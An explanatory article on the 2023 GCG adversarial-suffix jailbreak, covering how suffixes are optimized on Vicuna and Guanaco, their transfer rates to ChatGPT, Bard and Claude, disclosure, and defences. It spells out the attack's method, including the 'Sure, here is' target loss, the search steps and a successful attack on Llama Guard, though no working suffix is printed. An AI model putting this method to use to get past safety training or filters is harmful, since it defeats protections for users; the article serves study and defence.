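# Adversarial suffixes built on open models and their transfer to ChatGPT, Bard and Claude

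## How the suffixes were made on open models

An adversarial suffix is a string of text added to the end of a request to make an AI chatbot comply instead of refusing. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) described a way to produce these strings automatically. The researchers built their suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two small families of models that anyone could download, and then tried them on ChatGPT, Bard, Claude and LLaMA-2-Chat. The suffixes are mostly nonsense to a human reader, but they got these chatbots to answer some requests that they normally refuse. Success rates varied widely between chatbots.

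### Refusals, and access to a model's weights

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The chat software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train a model on a very large amount of text from the internet, including much that they don't want it to repeat. They then fine-tune it (train it further) on example conversations and on human judgments of which answers are better. Some of the examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, and the model generalizes from these to harmful requests that were not in the examples. Kolter (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a talk on the paper he co-wrote, said that this fine-tuning does not erase the harmful knowledge and that developers have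 only "plastered over" it.

Researchers in computer vision had known for about a decade that a small, well-chosen change to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. They call such inputs adversarial examples. The equivalent for chatbots in early 2023 was the jailbreak, a prompt written by hand, often around an invented scenario. Automatic searches for jailbreaks had worked poorly, partly because a program can change a pixel by any amount but can only change a token by replacing it with another.

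An attacker with white-box access can see a model's weights and use them to compute gradients, which estimate how the model's output would shift if the input changed slightly. An attacker with black-box access can only send text and read the reply, and the public had only this kind of access to ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. An attacker can instead build the attack on an open model (the source model) and then try it on the closed one (the target model). Success on a target model that was not among the source models is called transfer. How often it happens is hard to predict. For image classifiers, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) put the share of adversarial examples that transfer at anything from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data.

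LMSYS, an academic group, released Vicuna in March 2023. According to its announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), the group fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted to a sharing site. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost around $300. The group warned that it had not sufficiently optimized the model for safety.

Guanaco also starts from LLaMA, but Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, fine-tuned it on dialogues written by volunteers, under rules that forbade the use of GPT models. They described Vicuna as a distillation of OpenAI's models, meaning that it was trained on those models' outputs. This difference is one possible explanation for the high success rates on ChatGPT. Vicuna and Guanaco were only fine-tuned, so they learned whatever they know about refusing by imitating example answers, without the further training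 on preference judgments that commercial chatbots received.

### Aiming at the first words of the answer

An automatic search needs a number to improve. The obvious choice would be the probability of some complete harmful answer, but Zou and colleagues saw two problems with that. A request has many acceptable answers, and the one the attacker happens to write down may be an unlikely one for the model. It also fits only one request, and they wanted a universal suffix, which works on many. So they specified only how the answer should begin: an affirmative phrase such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. The quantity to minimize, called the loss, is

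L = −log p(target opening | request + suffix)

The probability of the whole opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed on the assumption that the earlier ones are already in place. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

L = −[log p(t₁ | request + suffix) + log p(t₂ | request + suffix + t₁) + …]

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the opening. A loss of zero would mean that the model is certain to begin that way. The request stays as it is, and so do the model's weights and the hidden template that chat software wraps around a user's message. Only the tokens of the suffix change.

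Restating the request in the target response helps ensure that the model agrees to that request and not to something else. In earlier attacks on models that take both images and text, targeting only the first token had often been enough. With text only, a suffix could make "Sure" more likely by changing the subject, for instance by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke, and the model would then agree to tell the joke instead of answering the question.

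The search is rewarded only for the opening of the answer. Zou and colleagues relied on the model to continue from there, and found that it usually did. The opening seemed to switch the model into a "mode" in which it went on to answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gave a fuller explanation. It compared chat models with their base models, token by token, along the text of harmful answers. Their predictions differed clearly for the first few tokens and were much more similar after that, so safety training had mostly changed how an answer starts.

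The Llama-2-7B base model, which has no safety training, gave harmful output on 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions, but on only 2.1% when researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The researchers also gave safety-trained Llama and Gemma models the first tokens of a harmful answer, and as they supplied more tokens, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. Ordinary training gives a model little practice at stopping a harmful answer it has already begun. People who write example refusals do not comply for a sentence and then stop, and a model that learns to open with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that preference training could penalize.

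*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traces this to how language models learn. Once a refusal has begun, even a base model predicts the rest of it fairly well. Training changes a model little where its predictions are already good, so it mostly changes the predictions for the opening tokens. The paper's proof assumes that the model is almost certain of each later token, but the measured probabilities were nearer 0.5, so the proof supports only a tendency.

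Researchers still treat the basic observation as sound, and *ShallowDefend* (2026), a defence paper from October, takes it as the known condition of current models. Kolter's image of plaster over a wall goes further than the evidence, though. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, accepts that some refusal behaviour sits in identifiable components of particular models, but denies that this makes safety as a whole an added filter.

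If the opening matters so much, the simplest attack is to type it directly into the model's answer, which anyone can do on an open model. On an ordinary chatbot page, the user controls only their own message, so the attacker adds a suffix to that message to get the model to write the opening itself.

### The search for better tokens

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, is the search method. It begins with a placeholder suffix of 20 tokens, all the same punctuation mark, and repeats four steps:

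1. Compute the gradient of the loss at every position in the suffix. This gives an estimate, for each token in the vocabulary, of how much the loss would change if that token stood there.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most promising estimates.
3. Draw 512 single-token swaps at random from these shortlists, run the model on each altered suffix and compute its exact loss.
4. Keep the altered suffix with the lowest loss and start again from it.

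In the paper's experiments, the search ran for 500 rounds. The LLaMA vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix allows about 640,000 single swaps, far too many to try in every round. The gradient-based shortlists cut these to 5,120, and the random draw cuts them to 512.

GCG uses the gradient only to make the shortlist because it is a poor guide to what a swap will do. Inside the model, a token starts out as a long row of zeros with a single one marking its place in the vocabulary. The gradient estimates the effect of adding "a little bit of" another token, as Wang, another co-author, puts it in the slides *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*. A real swap replaces the whole token, and the estimate may be badly off for a change that large, so GCG checks a sample of swaps exactly.

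An attacker could avoid the problem by optimizing the continuous vectors that a model converts its tokens into. Zou and colleagues found such attacks almost trivial to construct. But the resulting vectors usually don't match any actual tokens, so they can't be entered into public chatbots, which accept only text.

Very little of this was new, and Kolter called the method "about the simplest thing you could possibly do" with gradient information. Its closest predecessor is AutoPrompt, which Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) built for the harmless purpose of finding prompts that bring out what a model has learned about, say, the sentiment of film reviews. Both methods shortlist tokens by gradient, score the candidates exactly and keep the best, but AutoPrompt chooses one position before each round and considers swaps only there. GCG draws its candidates from all positions, so it doesn't spend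 a whole round on a position where no swap would help much.

With the same number of candidates per round, GCG did much better than AutoPrompt on the harder tasks. Zou and colleagues ran a separate search for each of 100 harmful strings, trying to make Vicuna-7B output it word for word. GCG succeeded on 88 strings and AutoPrompt on 25.

### One suffix for many requests and several models

A suffix that GCG fits to one request on one model may depend on quirks of both. To get a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues optimized a single string over 25 harmful requests. Each request has its own target opening and therefore its own loss, and the search looks for swaps that lower the sum of these losses. The search starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than using all 25 from the start.

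The procedure handles several models in the same way, by adding more terms to the sum. Their gradients can be added only if the models share a vocabulary, so that each entry refers to the same token in every model. Vicuna and Guanaco share one because both are derived from LLaMA. The procedure clips each gradient to a standard length before adding them, so that no single gradient determines the shortlist.

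A toy case with two models and one request shows how summing affects the choice of swap. Each model gives the target opening a probability of 0.01, and the search can choose between two swaps.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current suffix | 0.01 | 0.01 | 9.21 |
| Swap A | 0.10 | 0.005 | 7.60 |
| Swap B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5.99 |

An attacker who had only Model 1 would choose swap A, which makes the opening ten times as likely on that model. But swap A halves the probability on Model 2. Swap B helps Model 1 less but raises the probability on both models, and it has the lower total, so the search keeps B. Swap A would win narrowly on the plain average of the two probabilities, 0.0525 to 0.05, but a sum of logarithms heavily penalizes a very low probability on either model. A large enough gain on one model can still outweigh a loss on the other. If swap A had raised the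 probability on Model 1 to 0.60, the search would have kept A despite the drop on Model 2.

The hope is that a swap that helps on several models exploits something they have in common, and that models outside the set share it. This idea also came from work on images. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) proposed that an image that fools several classifiers is more likely to fool another. It tested this by holding out each of five models in turn and attacking it with images built on the other four.

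Zou and colleagues made three suffixes for the transfer experiments. Two came from runs on both Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B with different random seeds, and the third came from a run that added Guanaco. The paper is inconsistent about which models the third run used. Its introduction lists three, with Guanaco only in the 7B size, while the experiments section lists four, with Guanaco in 7B and 13B.

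A low loss on the source models does not guarantee transfer. In the run that included Guanaco, success on closed models rose during the first half of the optimization and then began to fall, although the loss on the source models was still falling slowly. Zou and colleagues took this as a sign that the search was overfitting late in the run, probably by exploiting peculiarities of Vicuna and Guanaco that other models do not share.

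### Transfer before 2023

Some evidence already existed that strings of this kind could transfer between language models. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used gradients to find a six-token string that made the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, produce racist text. They judged 63% of the samples explicitly racist. The same string worked nearly as well on the 345-million-parameter version, at 58%. They also noted that universal strings appeal to attackers because, once one exists, anyone can use it without access to the target model's internals.

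The 2023 paper cites a second result, that "roughly half" of a set of three-token prompts optimized on GPT-2 to produce toxic text transferred to a version of GPT-3. The source, *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023), reports that GPT-3 produced the same first token as GPT-2 for half of the 100 prompts tested, but toxic text for only 20%. The apparent rate of transfer therefore depended on what counted as a success. Both studies moved prompts between models of the same GPT line, and neither aimed to overcome a chatbot's trained refusals.

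The 2023 attack had to work on models from other companies, some of which split text into different tokens. In the last step, Zou and colleagues pasted the finished suffixes into the chatbots without optimizing them further.

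## The success rates reported in 2023

The transfer test used 388 harmful requests excluded from the search for suffixes. They came from AdvBench, a benchmark of 500 harmful requests and 500 harmful strings that Zou and colleagues released with their paper. An uncensored model related to Vicuna generated the requests from 50 examples the researchers wrote. Most are one-sentence commands about crime, hacking or abuse.

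### Counting a success

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these requests that a model made "a reasonable attempt" to fulfil. The reply did not have to be correct, because models differ in how accurate they are on topics such as explosives. When a reply might have been a refusal or an evasion, a person decided whether it counted.

This is a fairly lenient rule. In his talk, Kolter used a suffix to get ChatGPT to write a tutorial on hot-wiring a car, then admitted he had no idea whether the instructions were right. The reply would still have counted as a success. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that the choice of judge strongly affects measured transfer. Weak automatic judges often labelled any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, even when it contained nothing harmful. Human readers can avoid the crudest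 of these mistakes, but the 2023 rates still measure how often the models complied, and some of the replies counted may have been useless.

The researchers tested five closed models through their programming interfaces (APIs), which lacked the input filter on Claude's chat page. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time, and PaLM-2 was the Google model behind Bard. The "Claude-1" column refers to claude-instant-1, a lighter model than the full Claude 1. On the project's web page, Zou and colleagues note that their sample ChatGPT answers also came through the API and that the public ChatGPT page might behave slightly differently.

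The researchers set the temperature to 0 for the GPT and Claude models, so that each model always picked its most probable next token and gave the same or nearly the same reply each time. For PaLM-2, they kept the default settings, which include some randomness, because these produced harmful answers more often. They drew eight PaLM-2 replies to each request and counted a success if any of them complied.

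This makes PaLM-2's rates hard to compare with the others. If every request had the same chance p of getting a harmful reply on a single try, the chance of at least one in eight tries would be 1 − (1 − p)⁸, and a p of only about 5.4% would produce the 36.1% reported for one of the suffixes. If PaLM-2 instead always complied with some requests and never with the rest, the single-reply rate would also be 36.1%. The true single-reply rate lies between these two extremes. Repeated sampling alone did not defeat the refusals, since PaLM-2's rate for requests with no suffix was zero.

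### Rates on the closed models

The table gives the ASR in percent for each model.

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Claude-2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Suffix from Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
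| All three suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Ensemble score | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The second row is a control. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model open with an agreeable phrase, and the prompts in this row ask for that phrase in plain English. This raised the success rate slightly on the GPT models and not at all on the other three, so most of the effect in the later rows comes from the optimized strings.

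GPT-4 answered 8.0% of the requests, about 31 of the 388, with no attack. Some of the attacks' successes against it in the later rows are probably requests it would have answered anyway. The highest success rate for Claude 2 was 2.1%, or eight requests.

No single suffix worked best on every model. The suffix built on a set of models that included Guanaco did far better on Claude-1 than the Vicuna suffixes, but worse on GPT-4. Joining all three suffixes into one string raised the rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6% and lowered it on GPT-4. Zou and colleagues found that GPT-4 more often failed to understand the longer input and asked for clarification. PaLM-2's rate fell by more than half, and the paper does not explain why.

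### What the ensemble score hides

For the ensemble score, the researchers tried the three short suffixes and the joined one on each request, and counted a success if any of the four worked. The score is a reasonable measure of the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, but it reveals little about how well any one suffix transfers. For PaLM-2, it allows up to 32 replies per request.

The ensemble score is also the one readers were most likely to see. Wang's slides compare "No Attack" with "With Attack", and the "With Attack" bars show only ensemble scores, including 87% for GPT-3.5. Kolter told his audience in December 2023 that his live attack on GPT-3.5 worked "about half the time", much closer to the 47.4% success rate of the best short suffix.

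A high ensemble score could come from suffixes that each break a different set of requests, or from one good suffix and several that add little. The GPT-4 column allows a rough check, which the paper does not make. Three of the four suffixes have their own rates in the table: 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2%. If their successes were independent of one another, the share of requests on which at least one of them worked would be

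1 − (0.655 × 0.709 × 0.758) ≈ 0.65

Including the fourth suffix, the weaker of the two from Vicuna, could not lower this 65%. The reported score is 46.9%, so the suffixes tended to succeed on the same requests.

Some overlap is expected, because the joined suffix contains the other three. But the two short suffixes in the table would together reach about 54% if they were independent, which is also higher than the full ensemble's rate. The three-suffix calculation gives 93% for GPT-3.5, against a reported 86.6%, and 63% for Claude-1, against 47.9%. For PaLM-2 it gives 63%, slightly below the reported 66.0%. The fourth suffix could account for that difference, so the PaLM-2 result doesn't show whether the suffixes overlap.

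The most likely reason for the overlap is that some requests are much easier than others. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) studied suffixes moved between requests on the same model, and found that on Vicuna and Llama 2 the successes were concentrated around particular requests and suffixes. In 2023 one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which the attack had failed against GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked. A request's difficulty therefore depended partly on its wording, so a success rate measured on AdvBench's exact sentences may not hold when the same requests are reworded.

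Some figures in the paper's text differ from those in its table. The overview gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, but the table gives 86.6% and 46.9%, and the introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two together. The overview also attributes its figures to suffixes built on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. In the table, those suffixes reached only about 34% on either GPT model, and the high scores come from the ensemble, which includes the suffix built with Guanaco. The table is the better source because it at least states what each figure counts.

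The caption to the paper's first figure goes further than any of these numbers. It describes a single adversarial prompt that "consistently" gets past the safety training of ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and LLaMA-2. But the appendix shows different suffixes for ChatGPT, Bard and LLaMA-2, and the Claude 2 example worked only when the harmful request followed a word game written by a person. Without such preparation, the best single suffix worked on 1.8% of requests to Claude 2.

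### LLaMA-2-Chat and other open models

The paper reports high rates on LLaMA-2-Chat, Meta's safety-trained open model, but these come from direct attacks, which don't measure transfer because the suffix is optimized on the same model it is tested on. The researchers ran GCG on the 7B version, with full access to its weights, and optimized one suffix over 25 requests. It worked on 88% of those 25 and on 84% of 100 others. The same procedure on Vicuna-7B gave 100% and 98%. AutoPrompt, an older search method, reached only 36% and 35% on LLaMA-2-Chat, so GCG was much more effective on that model.

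The success of even the direct attack varied. When the researchers optimized a separate suffix for each of 100 requests, the success rate on LLaMA-2-Chat was only 56%. This was lower than the rate for a universal suffix, although a suffix built for a single request might be expected to do better on that request.

The evidence for transfer to LLaMA-2-Chat is much thinner, consisting of a bar in a chart of open models and a screenshot from a copy of the model hosted by another company, Perplexity. The paper's tables and prose give no transfer rate for it, and in 2024 tests, suffixes largely failed to transfer to this model. The chart is also hard to interpret, because the caption describes each main bar as the average over all the suffixes, while the text describes it as the best of three.

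The other open targets included Pythia-12B, Falcon-7B, MPT-7B, ChatGLM-6B and Stable-Vicuna. Zou and colleagues report success close to 100% on several models outside the source set, and a much lower rate on ChatGLM-6B. The results on Pythia and Stable-Vicuna are not strong evidence for transfer. On Pythia, the plain instruction to start with "Sure, here's" also reached nearly 100%, which left almost no room for the suffix to improve the rate. Stable-Vicuna descends from Vicuna, one of the source models.

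### Overfitting to the source models

The researchers kept the suffix with the lowest loss on the source models from each 500-round run. Transfer was already declining late in the run that included Guanaco, so an earlier suffix from that run may have transferred better than the one they kept. If so, the table understates the success rate that run could have produced. An attacker can't easily know when to stop, because finding out when transfer peaks requires testing suffixes on the target.

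*AnchorRep* (2026), a paper on defences, reported a similar result for suffixes moved between requests on a single model, Mistral. Suffixes with a relatively high loss on their original request worked on other requests 71.3% of the time, against 46.3% for those with a low loss. The 2023 transfer was between models rather than requests, but in both cases suffixes that fit their source more closely transferred less well.

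### Why the suffixes transferred

Zou and colleagues first suggested distillation as the reason the suffixes worked better on the GPT models. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, so it may have picked up some of ChatGPT's weaknesses, and a suffix that exploits them in Vicuna would then work on ChatGPT too. The paper's abstract hints at this explanation when it describes transfer as much more successful against the GPT models.

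The table only partly supports the distillation explanation. GPT-3.5 has the highest rate in three of the four rows that use suffixes, and the Vicuna suffixes do badly on both Claude models. But those suffixes reached 34.3% on GPT-3.5, 34.5% on GPT-4 and 31.7% on PaLM-2, a Google model that Vicuna did not learn from, although the eight tries per request may have inflated the PaLM-2 figure. The effect of adding Guanaco to the source models would not be expected from distillation either, because Guanaco's training data excluded GPT outputs. With Guanaco added, the rate rose from 34.3% to 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and from 2.6% to 37.6% on Claude-1. However, each row is based on one or two runs of a partly random search, and the paper does not show how much the rates vary between runs, so the jump on Claude-1 may be partly due to luck.

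The researchers proposed a better test, which was to distil open models from Claude or GPT-4 and see whether attacks on those targets improved. The December 2023 revision of the paper includes a first attempt, in which suffixes optimized on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs transferred better than suffixes from the other source models. The distillation hypothesis predicts a gain on Claude in particular, but the chart of these results shows an average over several closed models, so readers can't tell whether the gain was on Claude. The paper's discussion section still describes the test as future work.

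Angell and colleagues later ran a cleaner version on open models. They fine-tuned a student model on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, and added the student's own refusals so that it would keep its safety training. The training data included none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests. They did this for three pairs, with the student and teacher in each pair coming from different model families.

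The measure of similarity between two models uses 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, each model gets a list of the 100 other prompts that it represents most similarly in its internal activations. The score is the overlap between the two models' lists, from 0 for none to 1 for identical lists. Distillation raised the score from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two. Transfer to the teacher also rose in all three pairs, both for a fixed collection of jailbreaks and for new GCG suffixes optimized on the student.

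This is good evidence that distillation can cause transfer, even when the student learns only from harmless answers. It doesn't show that transfer requires distillation. Among the 20 models that Angell and colleagues compared, some pairs with low similarity also had high transfer.

By the end of 2023 Kolter thought that distillation was not enough, because it could not explain how well the suffixes did on models other than ChatGPT. He also dismissed similar architecture as a cause. He preferred the explanation that all these models learn from much the same text and so pick up the same "non-robust features". In image research, where the term comes from, these are patterns that people overlook or find meaningless but that help a classifier get the right answer. For instance, a faint texture might be common in photographs of dogs. Two classifiers trained on similar photographs will both learn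 to use the texture, and an attacker who adds it to a picture of a cat may fool both. Kolter guessed that some strings of apparent nonsense work like this in text, and that reading them as an instruction to comply helps a model predict its training data.

This would explain transfer to PaLM-2 and why adding a source model from outside the GPT line could help. It also fits the results of Angell and colleagues, if models trained on similar text come to represent prompts in similar ways. But Kolter presented it as a hypothesis. When an audience member asked whether the team had looked for training documents that resemble the suffixes, he said they had not.

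The suffixes may also transfer partly for a simpler reason, which is that some contain readable phrases. Zou and colleagues found one that roughly asks the model to begin with the agreeable opening, and Kolter mentioned another that people had already discovered by hand as a jailbreak. Any model that follows instructions might respond to such phrases, whatever its training data. The researchers had the impression that suffixes optimized over more requests and models were more often readable, which might help explain why those suffixes transfer. Readability can't be the whole explanation, because plainly asking for "Sure, here's" achieved so little.

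None of these ideas explains the gap between the two Claude models. The suffix built with Guanaco worked on 37.6% of requests to Claude 1 and 1.8% of requests to Claude 2, and two models from one company seem unlikely to differ that much in their training text. Kolter suspected that Anthropic had done something new to protect Claude 2, and said that Claude 1 had since become much more robust as well. A difference in safety training would fit a later result. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* found that suffixes optimized on Llama 3.2 transferred better to Qwen, which has weaker safety training, than suffixes from Qwen did to Llama. Transfer from Vicuna to Claude 2 also goes from weaker to stronger safety training, the harder direction in that experiment.

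## Disclosure to the companies and the blocking of published suffixes

The paper came out on Thursday, July 27, 2023. In it, Zou and colleagues say they had already shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, but they don't give a date. Metz (2023) reported in *The New York Times* that the researchers disclosed their methods to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "earlier in the week". If the preliminary results went out at the same time, the companies had a few days' notice at most. Metz doesn't list Meta, which had released LLaMA-2-Chat for anyone to download and so could not have blocked the suffixes on copies that people already had.

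A few days is short by the standards of security research, where people who find a flaw usually tell the maker privately and allow time for a fix. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) recommends giving 60 to 90 days' notice of attacks on language software and acknowledging the disclosure in the published paper. Zou and colleagues included that acknowledgement, and their paper came out two years before the recommendation. Practice still varies. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, found that some researchers release their code openly while others hold it back for a time. The survey endorses neither approach, but it encourages researchers to consider contacting providers first, particularly when an attack transfers to closed systems that are in use.

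A waiting period is most useful when a fix is possible. On their web page, Zou and colleagues said it was unclear whether companies could ever fully patch this behaviour, since researchers had spent ten years on the same problem in computer vision without solving it. Three months' notice would have let the companies block the sample strings before newspapers printed them, but it probably would not have led to a full fix.

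### What the researchers released

The researchers released the paper, the code, the AdvBench requests and some example suffixes. According to Metz, they held back other suffixes to prevent widespread misuse. This was a modest precaution, because anyone with the code and a suitable computer could make new ones. In the paper's discussion section, the researchers say they avoid quoting full prompts to limit harm, but the appendix reproduces sample exchanges with ChatGPT, Bard and LLaMA-2 in which the suffixes are legible.

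The researchers defended publishing in full by arguing that the method was simple, that similar techniques were already in the literature, and that any dedicated team would eventually have found it. They expected the suffixes to add little harm for the time being, because handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating widely, but thought the danger would grow as companies let language models act without supervision. Wang told students that the team wanted to raise awareness "before we rush full speed into this".

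The researchers claim that anyone could have found the method, yet they also stress that earlier automatic attacks on safety-trained chatbots had mostly failed. Both can be true, since the techniques were public and only the right combination was missing. But publishing that combination with working code saved other people the effort of finding it.

It also changed what later researchers considered safe to release. *AmpleGCG* (2024) describes a model trained to generate suffixes. The researchers decided not to put the model online because malicious users could quickly deploy it against both open and closed models. They did plan to release the code they had built on GCG, reasoning that GCG's code was already public and theirs would add no significant risk.

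The outside experts Metz quoted did not object to publication. Somesh Jha, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who also worked for Google, called the paper "a game changer" that could force the industry to rethink its guardrails. Aviv Ovadya of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who had helped test the model behind ChatGPT before its release, said it showed how brittle those defences were.

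Meta drew sharper criticism for letting anyone download its models. It came from *AI Safety Newsletter #17*, published by the Center for AI Safety, where Wang worked. The newsletter presents the attack as a risk created by LLaMA 2 and concludes that one open model can endanger many other systems. The general point follows from the experiments, but LLaMA 2 is the wrong example, because the source models in the transfer tests descend from the first LLaMA, which the newsletter itself says became public unintentionally. The newsletter also says the suffixes make "any model's safety controls" fail, although they hardly ever worked on Claude 2.

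### The companies' responses

All three companies with closed chatbots gave Metz a statement. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's interim head of policy and societal impacts, said the company was researching ways to stop such attacks and that "there is more work to be done". Hannah Wong of OpenAI thanked the researchers for disclosing the attacks and said the company was consistently working to make its models more robust. Elijah Lawal of Google said Bard already had important guardrails "like the ones posited by this research", which Google would keep improving. The paper did not test any guardrails, so it is hard to tell which ones Lawal meant.

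Anthropic was a little more specific in a reply quoted in DailyAI's *New study reveals how easy it is to ‘jailbreak’ public AI models*. It said it was experimenting with ways to strengthen the model's guardrails and investigating "additional layers of defense", which distinguishes training the model to refuse from placing other software around it. OpenAI later told Science News, for its article *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?*, that it wanted to make its models safer "while also maintaining their usefulness and performance". None of the companies identified a particular change to a model or a filter in these statements.

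### Which strings stopped working

Despite the disclosure, at least one published suffix still worked on ChatGPT the day the paper came out. The software developer Simon Willison tried it using his own tool and reported that it "worked exactly as described" (Willison, 2023).

Reports of blocking soon followed. The Center for AI Safety wrote that the companies had taken "preliminary measures" but did not describe them. About a week after publication, Popular Science's *Researchers found a command that could ‘jailbreak’ chatbots like Bard and GPT* stated that many of the examples had stopped working. The article mentions no test and attributes the change to the disclosure, so it may be repeating the researchers' prediction that their examples would soon fail. Some months later, Science News wrote that developers had updated their chatbots to guard against the reported prompts. None of the three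 reports specifies which models changed or when.

Kolter gave a less flattering account in his December 2023 talk. He didn't think any company had stopped anything, except by adding a regex (a text search pattern) for the exact string that had appeared in the press. He guessed that the companies had added it because so many people were pasting in that string. This was an outsider's impression, but it fits what happened in his live demonstration.

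This was the request for a hot-wiring tutorial mentioned earlier, put to ChatGPT running GPT-3.5. Kolter expected the suffix to work about half the time, but ChatGPT complied on the first try, while warning that hot-wiring is illegal. It credited the tutorial to an author whose name was a fragment of the suffix. Kolter said GPT-4 was harder to attack, but that it could still be done.

The words Kolter read out from the suffix match, in the same order, the beginning of the one in the ChatGPT example in the July paper's appendix. A string that had been public for more than four months therefore still worked on the chatbot it was published against. The *Times* had printed a different string, so if OpenAI filtered only the one from the press, as Kolter supposed, the string in the appendix would have escaped the filter. One successful demonstration can't establish a success rate and isn't evidence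 about Bard or Claude, but it shows that OpenAI had not permanently blocked every published example.

Kolter said the attacks stopped working on ChatGPT about two months before the talk. ChatGPT would begin an answer, then break off and decline to continue. He thought OpenAI had added a moderation model, a second model that checks text for harmful content, and had then removed it because it interfered with ordinary use, but he said he could not confirm this.

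The explanation is plausible because attacks are rare. Suppose one message in 100,000 is an attack, and a filter blocks every attack but also one ordinary message in 1,000. It would then block about 100 ordinary messages for each attack. A regex for one long string of nonsense would block almost no ordinary messages, since nobody types that string by accident.

The evidence for a lasting change is better for Claude. Kolter said that Anthropic had "backported" Claude 2's robustness to Claude 1. On August 9, 2023, thirteen days after the paper, Anthropic's *Releasing Claude Instant 1.2* (2023) announced a new version of Claude Instant, the lighter model line that represents Claude 1 in the paper's results. Anthropic said the new version incorporated strengths of Claude 2 and was more resistant to jailbreaks in an automated evaluation. The announcement doesn't mention suffixes, and thirteen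 days is very little time to train and test a model in response, so this was more likely a general improvement that happened to help. Kolter's team could still break the newer Claude 1 with some manual rewording.

### Blocking a string and removing the weakness

A regex filter blocks only suffixes that match its pattern and does not change the model. An attacker can run the search again from a different random seed and get a suffix that the filter misses. LLaMA's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens. Nobody knows what share of these would work, but Kolter told Metz that an attacker could create as many working suffixes as they wanted in a short time.

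Kolter saw one reason for hope in the fact that the search, though partly random, kept finding the handmade jailbreak phrase mentioned earlier, which asks the model to write the opposite afterwards. If separate searches keep arriving at the same few phrases, there may be fewer kinds of working suffix than the number of possible strings suggests, and developers might be able to train against them.

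Adversarial training teaches a model to refuse requests that carry adversarial suffixes. Kolter expected it to fail against an attacker with the model's weights, who would just search for another suffix. He thought it would stop suffixes from transferring to a closed model, at least until attackers found a better stand-in for that model. A company could therefore block the suffixes copied in 2023 without making its model robust in general. In image recognition, adversarial training has made classifiers noticeably worse at their normal task, and Zou and colleagues left open whether the same would happen to language models.

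### Filters around the model

The other approach is to screen the text that goes in or comes out, without changing the model. The input filter on Claude's chat page was an early example. In many cases the page returned no answer, apparently because the filter had flagged the message as inappropriate before the model processed it. The paper suggests that the filter may have lowered the attack's success on Claude, but the filter can't explain the low rates in the results table, because those tests used the unfiltered API. The filter also failed to block the Claude 2 example described earlier, in which a word game had replaced the key terms of the request.

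Zou and colleagues expected filters of this kind to fail eventually, as detectors for adversarial images had, because an attacker can search for an input that fools both the filter and the model. When Meta released Llama Guard, an open model that labels conversations as safe or unsafe, Kolter's team ran GCG on it the same day. They found a string that made it label a request for bomb-making instructions as safe, and Kolter said the same string worked on any other content. Meta replied that it had not designed the tool to withstand such attacks. Llama Guard was easy to attack because its weights were public. Kolter acknowledged that filters make an attack much harder when the attacker has only black-box access.

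A perplexity filter uses the most obvious feature of the suffixes, which is that they look like nonsense. It runs a language model over the user's message and measures how improbable the text is. For a message of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−[log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + …] / n)

The terms in the brackets are log-probabilities like those GCG adds up in its loss, but for the user's message instead of the model's answer. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20, and at 1 in 5,000 it is 5,000. The filter rejects any message whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold. GCG is easy to catch this way because its loss has no term that favors natural language.

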